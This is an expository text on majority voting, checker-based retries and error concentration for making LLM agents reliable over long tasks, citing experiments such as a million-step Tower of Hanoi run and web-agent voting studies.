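When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than a majority if it gets more votes than any other. Suppose each sample has a 0.4 probability of giving the right answer and a 0.1 probability of giving each of six wrong answers. A vote over five samples then picks the right answer about 60% of the time if the agent breaks ties at random. If a single wrong answer had the whole 0.6, the vote would pick the right answer 32% of the time.

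Right answers can split the vote too. If three equally good actions each have a probability of 0.2 and a bad one has 0.4, a single sample is good 60% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always picks the bad action.

Separate draws from one model on one input are independent, but they can all suffer from the same fault. If a tool has returned an outdated price, every vote starts from that price. The model may also be weak at particular steps. In the earlier example of two agents with a 1% error rate per step, voting would nearly eliminate the occasional slips of one agent but would not help the other, which always fails at certain steps. Two votes per step are enough to tell them apart, because both votes will be wrong at 0.01% of the steps if the errors are slips and at 1% if they are consistent. (This share estimates the average of (1 − p)², the squared bias of a pass-or-fail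 result.)

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied voting to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, handled a single move of the task. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule that determines the next move. It returned a move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. The calls did not include the reasoning from earlier ones.

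At each step, the system drew answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. With two options, the chance that the right answer wins follows from a symmetry. Suppose it wins after w + k right votes and w wrong ones. If we swap the right and wrong votes, we get an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The two sequences have probabilities

p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w and (1 − p)^(w+k) · p^w

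The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on w, so it also holds for the total chances of a right and a wrong result. One side eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1 and

Pr[right answer wins] = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A perfect run requires the right answer to win the vote at every step, so we raise the probability of winning one step to the power of 1,048,575, the number of moves. With p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run is almost zero for a required lead of k = 2 votes, about 34% for k = 3 and about 99% for k = 4. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But if p is below 0.5, a larger k makes the result worse.

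Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run and calculated that they needed k = 3. By the formula, k = 3 is enough if fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong. They report error rates of around 0.1% for answers of normal length.

The expected number of answers for s steps is roughly

s · k / (v · (2p − 1))

where v is the share of answers that the system doesn't discard. With k = 3 and few errors, this comes to a little over three million answers. If each had 256 tokens, the length of the shortest answer in the first round of votes, the model would have written about 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues compared models by projected total cost, and GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest of the proprietary ones, although GPT-4.1 nano cost less per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. Some reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake and needed only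 one answer per step.

Asking for many moves in each answer would have taken far more computation, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 and each answer contains 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would match either the correct sequence or the most likely wrong one.

The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, instead of repairing them. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the whole puzzle should have had at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired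 badly formatted ones.

The complete run contained no errors. A single success is compatible with a success probability as low as 5%, so the evidence for 95% reliability comes mainly from the formula and the measured error rates. An earlier test had looked for consistent errors by running the model twice on each of 10,000 random steps, and the two answers were never both wrong on the same step. But if the model always failed on 300 of the puzzle's steps, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

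### The step that took 18 votes

Almost all steps ended after three votes, but step 10,241 took 18, split among three different answers. The winning answer needed a lead of three, so it must have received between 8 and 10 votes, which means GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about half the time at this step. If the error rate were one in 1,000 at every step, voting would practically never take this long.

In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model misread which disk was on top of the third peg. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. The model treated disk 14 as the top one and concluded that it should move disk 13 there. One answer then put disk 13 at the beginning of the list and the other put it at the end, so they counted as different votes. If the system had compared only the moves, the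 wrong votes would have counted together and the right answer would have had a smaller lead.

One such step can make the whole run likely to fail. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with k = 3. The chance of a perfect run is then at most 23%, however reliable the other million steps are. Raising k to 10 lowers that limit to 1.7%. The problem would be hard to detect from the average error rate.

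### When errors gather at a few steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the error rate at every step of two puzzles, usually with 50 answers per step. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two groups. The models made almost no errors at most steps of this puzzle, but at a few "hard steps" they were wrong more than half the time.

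Voting fails at such steps. The table gives o4-mini's success rate for complete puzzles, with voting until one answer led by three:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per step | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. If small errors were accumulating evenly, the success rate would not rise again in the longer 16-piece puzzle. A hard step that occurs with 15 pieces but not with 16 explains the results better.

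Each answer contained both a move and the new position, so Pushkin and Abbé could separate choosing a move from carrying it out. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move. In Checkers Jumping, it usually chose correctly but wrote down the new position incorrectly, often leaving out a piece from a long row of identical letters. With 32 votes per step, it did little better when it was given the move than when it also had to choose it. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each piece its own label but did not test this. Labels marking the place of each digit did help in Raju and Netrapalli's multiplication experiment.

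Voting over repeated samples helps only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time at one step and 30% of the time at another, with only one possible wrong answer at each. Repeated draws give mixed results at both steps, and the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.21 in each case. But a majority vote over three samples raises the first probability to about 78% and lowers the second to about 22%. Which steps are error-prone is a systematic property of the model, while chance decides whether a given draw is wrong. Voting reduces only the effect of chance.

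A model can favor the wrong answer at a step it is able to get right. At the hardest step of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there. When it started two steps earlier and predicted several moves in a row, it got the same step right every time. The error therefore depended on the input as well as the step, so more votes on the same input would not have been the best remedy.

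LEAD uses this effect. It first draws several single-step answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves at a time from both the current and the previous position, and LEAD takes a vote on what these predictions imply for the current step. Predictions that contradict the moves already made don't count. For o4-mini and 13 pieces, this took about 4.7 times as many tokens as ordinary voting. LEAD can also miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 draws all agree on it 42% of the time, but 70 draws do so only 3% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé therefore raised the number of initial draws to 70 for GPT-5.2 and 17 pieces.

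The hard steps also differed much more between models than between repeated measurements of one model. Mixing votes from several models might therefore help, though Pushkin and Abbé did not try it. If one model is right 40% of the time at a step and another 95%, the right answer would average 67.5% of an evenly mixed vote and would usually win.

### Voting on an agent's next action

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested voting in less orderly surroundings. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to operate websites. At each step it drew several possible actions, another language-model call grouped those with the same meaning, and the agent carried out the most common one. These are the success rates on two benchmarks:

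| Actions drawn per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on WebArena-Lite, but going from 10 to 20 draws doubled token use without any gain. Success on Online-Mind2Web fell by a third, or 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues ran that benchmark only once and had a language model judge the results, but a drop that large over 300 tasks is unlikely to be chance alone.

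They think the likely cause is that similar actions with different wordings split the vote, even though the agent grouped actions by meaning. Voting also makes the agent's choices closer to greedy, so it may keep repeating an action that does nothing, as may have happened to Keshari's game-playing agents. Online-Mind2Web runs are longer, averaging 17 steps, which gives the agent more time to get stuck. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

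However, the drawn actions did include better choices. When the same model read the page and chose from a list of five draws, instead of counting votes, success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 20.2% to 27.4%. Success on WebArena-Lite barely changed, partly because the model sometimes rejected an action on which nearly all the draws agreed. Runs without such a rejection succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Some of this difference may arise because long runs are harder and also give the model more chances to reject such an action.

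Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent follow the vote when it was clear and asked the model to choose only when it was close. This raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Both figures are for the best of several thresholds, chosen on the same tasks, and the average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. Disagreement between samples is a useful warning of error, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

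### Retrying with a checker

An agent that can recognise the right answer doesn't need it to be the most common one. If each attempt is right with probability p = 0.3 and there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote over five attempts is right 16% of the time. If a perfect checker tests the five attempts instead, at least one passes 83% of the time (the agent's pass@5).

Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts a share α of successful attempts and a share β of failed ones, and the agent retries until it accepts one. The accepted attempt is then a real success with probability

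pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 79%. If β rises to 0.5, it falls to 44%. If α and β are equal, it is p, so retrying gains nothing. On a task the agent can never solve, such a checker eventually accepts a failure.

Agents are often bad at checking their own work. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave agents up to four attempts at search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Pass@k rose by about half on average between one attempt and four. The gains were smaller when the agents had to pick an attempt themselves, whether by majority vote or by comparing attempts in pairs, and results sometimes got worse with more attempts.

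Li and colleagues also had models judge their own attempts one at a time, and found that GPT-5 usually did worse as an outside judge than the models themselves. This comparison is weak because it measures only how often a judge accepts successful attempts. A judge that accepted every attempt would get a perfect score but be useless for deciding when to stop.

Automatic tests make retries practical for many programming tasks, provided the tests are sound. In other tasks, an attempt may have effects the agent can't undo, such as a sent email or a deleted folder. If the agent instead votes on actions before carrying them out, only the chosen action takes effect.

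### Tasks without clear steps

The million-step experiment had several features that most tasks lack. Meyerson and colleagues knew the steps in advance, and the prompt contained the strategy. Each step had one right answer that depended only on the current position and the previous move, so the system could count identical answers. The experiment shows that voting can make a model follow a known procedure reliably, but not that voting can help it find one.

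In software repair, many edits can be correct, and an agent often can't tell whether a step was right until much later. If an agent adopts the wrong diagnosis 70% of the time, as in one possible explanation for the Matplotlib failure, voting on the diagnosis would make the agent wrong more often. Voting on each later command would not help either, because every sample would start from a history that contains the wrong diagnosis.

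Written answers may also have little variation for a vote to remove. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They grouped each model's answers by meaning and returned the most typical answer from the largest group. With 32 samples per problem, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended requests, however, the largest gain for any model was 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale.

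This happened because the answers were nearly all alike. For a typical open-ended request, 97% of Qwen's answers fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" began similarly and differed only in the considerations they listed. The grouping may exaggerate the similarity, because it can treat answers with the same structure but different content as equivalent. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 produced more variety but lowered the quality of single answers by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only about 0.17 points.

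Voting may still work on some tasks without fixed steps if a model can divide them up. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents split multiplications into smaller problems and vote on both the splits and the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit ones. But multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways of dividing the work, so this result is weak evidence about tasks such as repairing software.
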